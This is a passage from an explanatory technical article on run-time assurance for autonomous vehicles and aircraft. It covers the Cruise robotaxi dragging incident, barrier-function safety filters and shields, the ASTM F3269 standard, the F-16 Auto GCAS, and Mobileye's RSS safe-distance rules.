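Retraining on the road would normally be hard to defend, because each update produces an untested network. The Simplex proof still holds after each update because it does not depend on the doer, but it requires the checker to know the full state of the system, which Phan and colleagues assume.

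### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

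Cruise had designed the pull-over as a fallback to get a car out of active traffic after an incident. Exponent found that the car's software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to decide where the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the lidar detected only her raised leg, and the software tracked her as beside the car. It therefore recorded a side impact, and the response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. If it had recorded a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so it kept driving to find a place to stop.

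Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes the case as evidence that developers must deal with insufficiencies as well as defects. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The manoeuvre ended because a wheel spun as her body resisted the car's motion. The mismatch between wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

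According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman goes further, arguing that the car should have stayed still until remote staff approved a move, simply because it had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away and had then lost her. Staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved at once. He advises that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath, is clear. That is sound for a city street at 25 mph. On a motorway, waiting in the lane carries the risk described earlier, so the right fallback depends on facts that the collision may have made uncertain.

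The two analyses also differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent's summary says that it might not have been able to. Koopman, using details from the same report, notes that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have prevented the impact.

Regulators acted largely because Cruise had not told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, as Cruise reported, it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, found that two of Cruise's crash reports had also omitted it. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and, as Newsday reported, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

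Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the meetings with regulators, but that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not interview the regulators, and it left the safety of the cars out of its scope. Koopman recommends reading both commissioned reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give.

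### Commands that lead to dead ends

Even a fallback that works perfectly may leave the passengers at the roadside. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, try to prevent this by having the checker predict whether the car can still finish its trip, as well as the risk of collision. The checker rejects a command that would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the remaining fuel budget, even if the driving is safe. Earlier rejection gives the fallback, which keeps to the lane and slows down, a better chance of preserving the trip.

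They tested this in a highway simulator with a planner that received deliberately faulty commands, in 108 runs per method. The planner alone completed 44% of its trips. A Simplex checker that looked only at driving safety, with no information about checkpoints or fuel, also completed 44%. The new checker completed 73%. It did better when it predicted further ahead. With a one-step prediction, it completed 52% of trips and the fallback stepped in about 17 times per run, while with four steps it completed 72% and the fallback stepped in about five times. The checker also rejected some feasible commands, up to 11% of them at one setting.

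In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had taken control but could not prevent the failure. In 24 of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Tsai and Hariri attribute most of these failures to the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic, rather than to late detection. They had not verified their fallback, and switching to it earlier cannot compensate for the lack of verification.

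## Correcting a command instead of switching controllers

In the designs described so far, the checker either accepts the doer's command or discards it, so a car that follows slightly too closely gets the same response as one about to crash. A filter instead passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command, so a car accelerating a little too hard accelerates less. Engineers call this correction projection. A later section describes a projection guard for the driving network TransFuser v6.

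### The barrier condition

Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which turns the car's state into a single number. The number is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of the safety envelope and negative outside it. A rule that h must never fall would keep the car safe, but the car could then never approach anything. The barrier condition lets h fall, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

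dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant the engineers choose. If α is 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 5 units per second when it is 10, by at most 1 when it is 2, and not at all when it is zero. Therefore h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

In the usual vehicle models, dh/dt has the form A + Bu, where u is the command and the filter can calculate A and B from the current state. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

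minimise (u − u_doer)²
subject to A + Bu ≥ −αh, with u within the limits of the engine and brakes

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. If the doer's command already meets the constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) uses such programs to control steering and driving force together. Safety limits are strict, and performance goals are relaxed when they conflict with those limits. The solution can be written as a formula, so the car does not need to run an optimiser. The tests were in CarSim, a vehicle simulator.

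### A car-following example

A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind another travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car must keep a gap of at least the distance it covers in two seconds, so h = D − 2v must not be negative, where D is the gap and v is the rear car's speed. RSS, covered in a later section, uses a fuller distance formula.

The gap shrinks by 5 m every second. Each m/s² of acceleration, a, also raises the required gap by 2 m every second, so dh/dt = −5 − 2a. With α at 0.5, the barrier condition becomes a ≤ (0.5h − 5)/2. Suppose the doer asks for 1 m/s² at each of these gaps:

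| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 | 5 m/s² | 1 m/s², unchanged |
| 64 m | 14 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s², unchanged |
| 60 m | 10 | 0 | hold speed |
| 54 m | 4 | −1.5 m/s² | brake gently |
| 50 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | brake moderately |

If the doer keeps commanding 1 m/s², the car slows towards 20 m/s and settles 40 m behind the car ahead. A larger α delays the correction. When α is 2 per second, the filter doesn't change the command until the gap is 53.5 m, and the change from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 2.5 m/s² then happens over 3.5 m instead of 14 m.

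The formula for h fails when the car is closing much faster. At 35 m/s behind a car doing 10 m/s, the required gap is 70 m. At exactly that gap, the barrier condition requires braking at 12.5 m/s², about twice the 6 m/s² available in the earlier example, so the car satisfies the distance rule but is already outside the recoverable set. Engineers can correct h by adding to the required gap the distance needed to slow to the other car's speed, (35 − 10)²/(2 × 6) ≈ 52 m, which raises the gap to 122 m. For the filter to work, every state in which h is positive or zero must be recoverable within the limits of the real brakes and tyres.

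### Predictive filters and shields

A formula like this is hard to find once steering is involved. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger avoid the need for one that covers every state in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). Their filter plans ahead at every step:

1. It searches for a short sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the doer's.
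2. The predicted states must break no limit, and the last one must lie in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. The system carries out the first command and keeps the rest as a backup plan.
4. If the next search finds nothing, the system follows the backup plan.

Black-Box Simplex stores sequences in a similar way, but accepts or rejects the doer's command without changing it. In the earlier braking example, the checker rejected the doer's 2 m/s² command once the gap to the obstacle fell below 27.0 m. At 26 m, a predictive filter could still allow about 1.1 m/s² if the throttle responds at once, but a tenth of a second later the car would have to brake at the full 6 m/s². Choosing the nearest safe command therefore does not guarantee a smooth ride. In the car-following example, the ride was smooth because α made the correction start early.

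In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small departures from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it penalises exceeding the limits instead of forbidding it. Its solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrated the method only on numerical examples.

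Shields come from reinforcement learning and suit rules about the order of events, such as "after stopping at a red light, do not enter the junction until the light is green". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. An algorithm combines the rules with a simplified model of the environment to generate a shield, which blocks any action that would break the rules. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, but it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

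Some shields offer the learner only safe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training, then hides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. In one test, an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. With the limit set at 0.01 or 0.001, shielded agents committed few violations during training. An unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but committed violations throughout training.

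### What filters and switches share

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that these methods have a common structure and calls them all "safety filters", including switches like those in the Simplex architecture. Each filter has a monitor that measures how safe a state or command is, a fallback, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens to an unsafe command. A switch replaces the unsafe command with the fallback's, while a barrier filter changes it to the nearest command that passes the monitor's check.

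A barrier filter depends on a fallback, which is easy to overlook because it may never run. The barrier function h is valid only if some controller can keep it from going negative. In the 35 m/s example, that controller is full braking.

Some filters simulate a backup manoeuvre to determine which commands are safe. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), which reviews three such methods, how much freedom the doer has depends on that manoeuvre. A car whose only backup is braking cannot use a gap that it could reach by swerving. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallbacks, selects the one that leaves the widest choice of commands, and solves a single quadratic program. Its tests included a simulated highway with changing friction and a real rover among pedestrians.

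### Choosing between a filter and a switch

Filters usually give a smoother ride than switches, though a switch that waits until the last moment leaves the doer in control for longest. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, compared such a switch with a barrier-type filter and found that the switch's interventions were often abrupt. Princeton University's account of the results reports less jerk, smoother inputs and more satisfied drivers with the filter.

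A switch is usually easier to prove safe than a filter because the proof depends on the fallback and the takeover rule. When a filter intervenes, its optimiser's output goes to the brakes and steering, so the optimiser's code and longest running time must also be verified. Calculating the solution with a formula removes much of this work. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) add in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that, for spacecraft, a filter can enforce many limits at once, while a switch generally handles one or a few and can be more conservative. This kind of filter needs access to low-level commands, so if the doer issues only waypoints, engineers must use a switch or adjust the waypoints.

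Finding h takes about as much computation as finding the recoverable set for a switch, since both describe the states from which a rescue is still possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of exact grid methods at about six continuous state variables. Beyond that, engineers can train a neural network to approximate h, but the proof no longer holds unless they verify the network separately. Both designs can avoid the need for h by simulating a backup manoeuvre.

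The two designs differ most when no command meets the conditions. In the car-following example, suppose another driver also travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 30 m ahead. Then h is −20, and the barrier condition requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. A switching design already has a backup controller for this case, though its response may not be enough. A filter needs a separate rule, such as braking as hard as possible. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements.

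Interventions by a switch are also easier to trace, because the log records when the fallback took over and which limit triggered it. A filter may alter hundreds of commands slightly, so an investigator needs both the proposed and the applied command at every step to work out whether the doer or the filter caused a manoeuvre.

### A filter on a full-size car

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues tested a filter on an electric passenger car near the limit of its grip (*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, 2026). Their h was a neural network that approximated the backward reachable tube of a model with eight state variables. It took the track edges, the friction coefficient and the size of possible disturbances as inputs, so one network could serve different tracks and surfaces.

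The filter did not compute how the network's output changes with each command, so it could not use a quadratic program. Instead, it compared 129 candidate commands, including the doer's, and chose the one closest to the doer's that met the barrier condition. If none did, a learned recovery controller took over.

A professional driver tried to steer a car out of a corridor 6.8 m wide on a dry test track while a safety filter corrected the driver's commands. The car reached 20.8 m/s (75 km/h) and accelerations of about 1 g, and it stayed inside the corridor in every session. The filter changed the driver's command 84.1% of the time overall, 99% near the edge of the safe set, and 15% in the tenth of samples with the most margin. Near the edge, it often steered the opposite way to the driver.

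The limit applied only to the car's centre of gravity, so the wheels on one side could have left the corridor without this counting as a violation. Neither doer was a learned policy. The second, an autonomous racing controller, also stayed inside the corridor with the filter on. Sahin and colleagues treat their network as uncertified, so the result is test evidence, not a proof.

The filter also depended on an accurate estimate of grip. In simulation, with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, the car left the corridor in 43% of runs when the filter assumed a value 0.20 too high and in 40% when it assumed one 0.20 too low. Underestimating grip caused failures because the overcautious commands could themselves take the car out. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, the car left in 73% of runs when the filter assumed 0.92, compared with 17% when it assumed 0.52. The real car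 stayed inside with assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, but Sahin and colleagues did not test it with the larger errors at which failures began in simulation.

### When the doer depends on the filter

If a filter is active during training, the doer may never experience the consequences of its unsafe commands. A filter that seldom intervenes can be especially misleading, because the doer may seem safe without it but still rely on it in the few situations where a mistake would be catastrophic. If the filter then fails or misses a pedestrian, the doer may not brake either.

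Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this dependence in 880 agents trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They tested each agent with the safeguard on and then off. The results below are for a switch that simulated its fallback, and for one training algorithm, PPO:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, safeguard on | Success, safeguard off |
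|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents succeeded every time in all four conditions. Dependence on the safeguard also varied between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so one good result is weak evidence about the next training run. Penalties for interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Agents trained without a safeguard but penalized for breaking the limits were consistently among the best when tested without one. Such training is possible in simulation but not on a public road.

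Agents trained with a filter succeeded earlier than agents trained with a switch, but needed more data to reach a high score. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the extra data to the filter's steady corrections, which keep the agent away from the safety boundary and give it less varied experience. They recommend a switch with a precomputed safe set.

Oh and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about doers that always keep their filter. They prove that training with a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run, provided the same filter stays on after training. A perfect filter intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible recoverable set. In simulation, they trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal or follow a circle. A filter that simulated its fallback allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the robot scored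 as well as or better than robots trained without a filter. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

Their proof covers the doer and filter together. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not apply to the doer alone. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), a study of building control, therefore recommends also testing the controller with its guard switched off. The study's own controller, trained to avoid interventions, remained the safest of the learned controllers in that test.

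## Run-time assurance in aviation and ASTM F3269

Aviation authorities normally approve software based on evidence that its developers know the purpose of every part. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, the code must meet its requirements and do nothing else. Engineers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code run during them. Any part that does not run indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

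That record is of little use for a neural network, whose code is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition. A single camera image runs nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which no engineer can trace to a requirement. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) concluded that neither test coverage nor formal proof could yet rule out unintended behaviour in learned components. Cofer, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, proposed accepting that such behaviour may occur and proving that it cannot affect the aircraft's safety.

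Purchased software raises the same difficulty when the supplier will not release the source code. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers both cases. One of its examples is car software that has a long service record but lacks the documentation required in aviation.

### From F3269-17 to F3269-21

The standards organisation ASTM International published the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, in 2017. It ran to nine pages and dealt mainly with drones. The 2021 edition has 21 pages and drops the words "unmanned" and "flight" from its title. ASTM still wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, but allows its use in crewed aircraft and ground systems.

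The second edition also lets the checker examine the doer's output directly, whereas in the first it watched the state of the aircraft. The protected system, which ASTM calls the Larger System, may now be a whole aircraft or only part of one. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, mentions propulsion and sensor fusion as possible uses. The revision also aimed to let developers upgrade the doer after certification with few changes to the approval. Sha's group had faced the same upgrade problem in factories.

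In June 2026, the GlobalSpec catalogue still listed ASTM's 2021 edition as active.

### The architecture, component by component

ASTM divides the design into an unassured function and four assured components:

| ASTM's name | What it receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function (the doer) | Any data, including data that no one has checked | Produce the normal output |
| Input Manager | All outside data, and the doer's output if the checker examines it | Check the data and report its accuracy, delay and update rate |
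| Safety Monitor (the checker) | Data from the Input Manager | Detect behaviour that would make the system unsafe, and select one source of output |
| RTA Switch | The doer's and fallbacks' outputs, and the Safety Monitor's selection | Pass on exactly one output at all times |
| Recovery Function (a fallback) | Only assured data from the Input Manager | Have an output ready when selected, and keep the system within its limits |

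The Complex Function needs no formal assurance, though ASTM tells designers not to use the architecture as a substitute for designing that function well. For the other four components, the required rigour depends on the harm that a failure of the Complex Function could cause. If the Complex Function's task calls for level A, the strictest level, then every component that bounds it also needs level A, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. The aircraft must therefore still meet the same standard of proof, but on smaller components. Car standards let designers split the rigour between two elements, as a later section explains.

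The Input Manager addresses a weakness that Crenshaw saw in the pendulum demonstrations, where a faulty sensor would have made both controllers fail. Its data conditioning removes or marks malformed and out-of-range values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. Its dynamic consistency check compares independent measurements using a model of how they should change together. If the GPS position jumps 300 metres in a second while the airspeed reads 50 m/s, at least one of the two is wrong. The check can't catch errors that are consistent with each other, so sensor independence matters as much as the code.

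ASTM also requires the switch to accept commands only from the Safety Monitor, so the doer cannot put itself back in control.

### Limits and delays

F3269-21 has two sets of limits. The Predefined Bounds mark the edge of safe operation, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, whether or not a crash follows. The Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold lies inside them. When the system crosses the threshold, a Recovery Function takes over, and one of three things happens:

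- The system returns inside the threshold and the doer resumes.
- The Recovery Function keeps the system within the bounds but cannot hand it back.
- The system breaks the bounds despite the Recovery Function.

ASTM counts the second outcome as safe, even though the aircraft may never finish its mission.

How far apart the two limits must be depends on delay. The 2021 edition requires the designer to account for all of it, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM's 2017 edition had named the parts, and a drone approaching the edge of its permitted area shows how they add up. Suppose it flies at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s²:

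1. Sensor data take 0.2 s to reach the Safety Monitor (the input delay).
2. The monitor and switch need 0.1 s (the decision delay).
3. The Recovery Function needs 0.3 s to start the manoeuvre. The total so far, 0.6 s, is the response time.
4. The drone takes another 5 s to stop, which makes the recovery time 5.6 s.

The drone covers 12 m before it starts braking and 50 m while braking, so the threshold must lie at least 62 m inside the boundary. Wind and position errors require extra margin.

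A larger margin also produces more needless interventions. The 2017 edition asked manufacturers to minimize these because false alarms undermine users' confidence. It also treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign of a bad doer. The 2021 edition asks designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, but gives no figure.

### Coverage and the choice between fallbacks

The protection works only where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. ASTM calls this region the RTA System Coverage and defines it with a formula:

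D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of operating points at which engineers have shown that one Recovery Function works, and each D_M is the corresponding set for one monitor. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the points in both sets. Suppose a drone's only fallbacks are a parachute that works above 50 m and a controlled landing function that needs GPS. Below 50 m without GPS, it has no fallback. ASTM forbids use of the system outside its coverage, so the designer must add a fallback for those conditions or prohibit flight in them.

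Taken literally, the formula overstates coverage because it counts a point as covered if any monitor and any Recovery Function work there, even if the monitor detects only boundary violations and the Recovery Function handles only engine trouble. Nagarajan and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable Recovery Function. A careful designer would therefore repeat the calculation for each hazard.

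When there are several Recovery Functions, the Safety Monitor needs a priority scheme that considers only those that are working and applicable. ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. If several monitors recommend different responses, an Arbitrator inside the Safety Monitor must choose one. For example, if the drone loses GPS near the edge of its area, one monitor might recommend hovering until the signal returns, and another might recommend opening the parachute before the drone drifts out. The standard doesn't specify the logic for this choice, and Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration among the problems that need more research.

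One example in the 2021 edition, from an official of the FAA (the US aviation regulator), describes an autopilot that learns in flight and has two fallbacks. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a Recovery Function takes over. The pilot is the second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

### What the applicant supplies, and what regulators accept

F3269 leaves the hardest engineering to the applicant, who defines the Larger System, carries out the safety assessment, sets the bounds, threshold and margins, and shows that each Recovery Function works wherever the design relies on it. The standard gives no method for computing a recoverable set and does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

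Following ASTM F3269 does not by itself earn approval. ASTM expected the 2017 edition to become one of several acceptable means of compliance, with the applicant and the authority agreeing on its use. According to the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with the functions it covers. FAA staff helped write that edition, but their involvement does not mean the FAA accepts it. FAA acceptance was still a goal for Cofer in 2020. He hoped the agency would agree that a developer could keep improving the doer without having the vehicle certified again.

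Europe's regulator, EASA, uses a risk assessment called SORA for its "specific" category of drone operations, with requirements that depend on the mission. A monitor can enforce the limits that the assessment assumes, such as altitude, speed and area. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones. If the aircraft crosses its permitted boundary, the system ends the flight so that it does not continue over a populated area.

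EASA also expects evidence about the learned component itself. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) points to the many assurance objectives in EASA's machine-learning guidelines, which extend to training data and the learning process, so a verified monitor does not exempt a network from scrutiny in Europe.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

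The best-known run-time assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has a human pilot as its doer. It takes over an F-16 when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an overview of the field, lists human pilots beside neural networks as possible complex controllers. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as its first worked example and classes the pilot as the unassured function, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

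The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The checker uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. The aircraft is recoverable, in the sense used earlier, if a roll and pull-up started now would clear the ground.

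A fixed minimum altitude would be a poor substitute for this prediction. An aircraft diving at 200 m/s and 30 degrees loses about 135 m of height in a 5 g pull-up. If the roll beforehand takes a second, the aircraft loses another 100 m, for a total of roughly 235 m. In a 60-degree dive the total is about 650 m. A checker that always acted at 650 m would interrupt many shallow dives that the pilot had under control, while one that always acted at 235 m would be far too late for steep dives.

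Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so needless interventions could make the system unusable. Air Combat Command, which oversees US fighter units, states that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The pilot can also override the system. In the first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", an Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin describes another save, in which a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The aircraft began to recover by itself, and the student woke up in time to help pull up.

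Before it entered service, testers logged 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014. Official counts of its saves differ slightly:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, earlier count (latest save July 2020) | 10 | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, later count | 11 | 12 |
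| Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |

The later, higher government count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and the earlier one comes from the laboratory's *Congressional Report Commends AFRL for Life Saving Collision Avoidance Technology*. Neither the higher government count nor Lockheed Martin's is dated, so they may differ only because the two organisations last updated their pages at different times.

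These counts are strong evidence that the fallback works, since in each save a crash was seconds away. They do not measure the rate of missed hazards or needless interventions. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths involve flying into terrain and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those. The laboratory helped develop the system, and the 98% figure describes what the system can do rather than a measured drop in accidents.

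Auto GCAS can also fail when the equipment that supplies its data fails. An F-16 crashed into the sea off Taiwan in January 2026, before the island's fleet had the system. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming its absence, because it cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data breaks down. Adding a checker to an old vehicle can also require replacing other equipment. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers first had to develop a partly digital replacement. The F-35 already has Auto GCAS, and in 2026 Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would add it to two more types.

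### A neural network on the taxiway

Collins Aerospace and Boeing tried the architecture with a learned doer. Boeing's network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the steering followed that estimate. Cofer's team at Collins added the checker and fallback, with two requirements: the aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway, and it should not stop on the runway unnecessarily.

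The checker needed its own estimate of the aircraft's position, and the team built three conventional monitors to supply it:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements to track sideways movement. The team preferred it when its expected error was lowest.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and also corrects the GPS estimate.
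- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations, starting from the last good estimate, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

Without the corrections, small errors build up. A sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s puts the GPS estimate 6 m off after a minute. A fourth monitor checked whether the current image resembled the network's training data, which helped determine when the system should return to normal after an intervention.

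The fallback had two levels, SLOW and HALT, chosen according to where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. Many doubtful situations could therefore be resolved without stopping on the runway. Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the code that selects the monitor and the fallback level, along with a proof that the code meets them.

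To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version had seen only morning images and drove at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and drove at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both demonstrations, but these were chosen examples, and Cofer gives no rate of failures or unnecessary stops. He also cautions that engineers may not always be able to build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They could on a taxiway, because a painted line and a GPS receiver are enough to show where the aircraft is.

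Other researchers then worked on the network as well as the checker. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to search for runway scenarios in which Boeing's system failed, and to retrain the network. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derived conditions that a taxiing network's outputs must satisfy for the aircraft to be safe, so that a monitor can check them in operation.

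*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver that receives more satellite signals than it needs can detect one that is inconsistent with the others. The landing system applies a similar test to the features that a network finds in the camera image. The network also estimates its uncertainty about each feature, and it has to be well calibrated because errors in these estimates make the test less reliable.

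### From aircraft to cars

Much of F3269 applies to a car with little change. A carmaker can calculate coverage over speeds, road types and weather, add up delays in the same way, and treat frequent interventions as a sign of a bad doer. The Auto GCAS prediction resembles the earlier braking example, with a pull-up in place of a stop.

The information a checker needs is much harder to obtain on a road. Auto GCAS can rely on a stored map because terrain does not move, so it does not have to detect mountains. Pedestrians and stopped lorries are not on a map, so a car's checker has to detect them with sensors, which brings back the perception problems that the architecture was meant to contain.

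Other traffic is a smaller problem for aircraft than for cars, because controllers and flight rules normally keep aircraft well apart. An F-16 that pulls up usually enters empty sky, whereas a car that brakes or swerves may be hit by another vehicle. Fighters do sometimes fly close together, so the Air Force needed another system to avoid collisions between them. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined version.

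The F-16 also gives control back to a trained pilot once it is clear of the ground, so the fallback has to work for only a few seconds. The pilot can then deal with whatever caused the problem, but a robotaxi has no such person on board.

Cofer's team had to deal with traffic in its next project, in which a learned component had to keep an aircraft well clear of others. The safety goal held only under stated assumptions about how the other aircraft would behave. A car's checker needs similar assumptions whenever there is traffic around the car.

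## Safe-distance rules and what they assume about other road users

A car in the middle lane of a busy highway has other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If the driver on the left steers into it, the car may be unable to avoid a collision, and braking makes a collision more likely if the driver behind does not brake too. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye use this case to show that no car in traffic can be absolutely safe. They argue that a ban on such situations would keep the car in the parking lot, because they arise on every highway with more than two lanes.

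If other drivers may do anything, the recoverable set of a car in traffic is empty, and a checker that required a recoverable state would never allow the car to start driving. Every practical checker therefore assumes limits on what other drivers will do, and its guarantee holds only while they stay within those limits.

### The rules of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took their limits from the duty of care, a principle of tort law under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns one interpretation of that duty into formulas. The aim is that the car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. RSS formalises five rules:

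1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

*Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, describes RSS as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions and adapts the rules to cars with human drivers. RSS suits a checker because it does not depend on how the doer plans.

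The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. The rear car responds after a delay and may brake less hard. The gap it needs is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max}

where the symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
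- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car may apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. For a stopped obstacle, the last term is zero and the formula gives 27.0 m, as in the earlier braking example.

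Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The front car may brake at 8 m/s².

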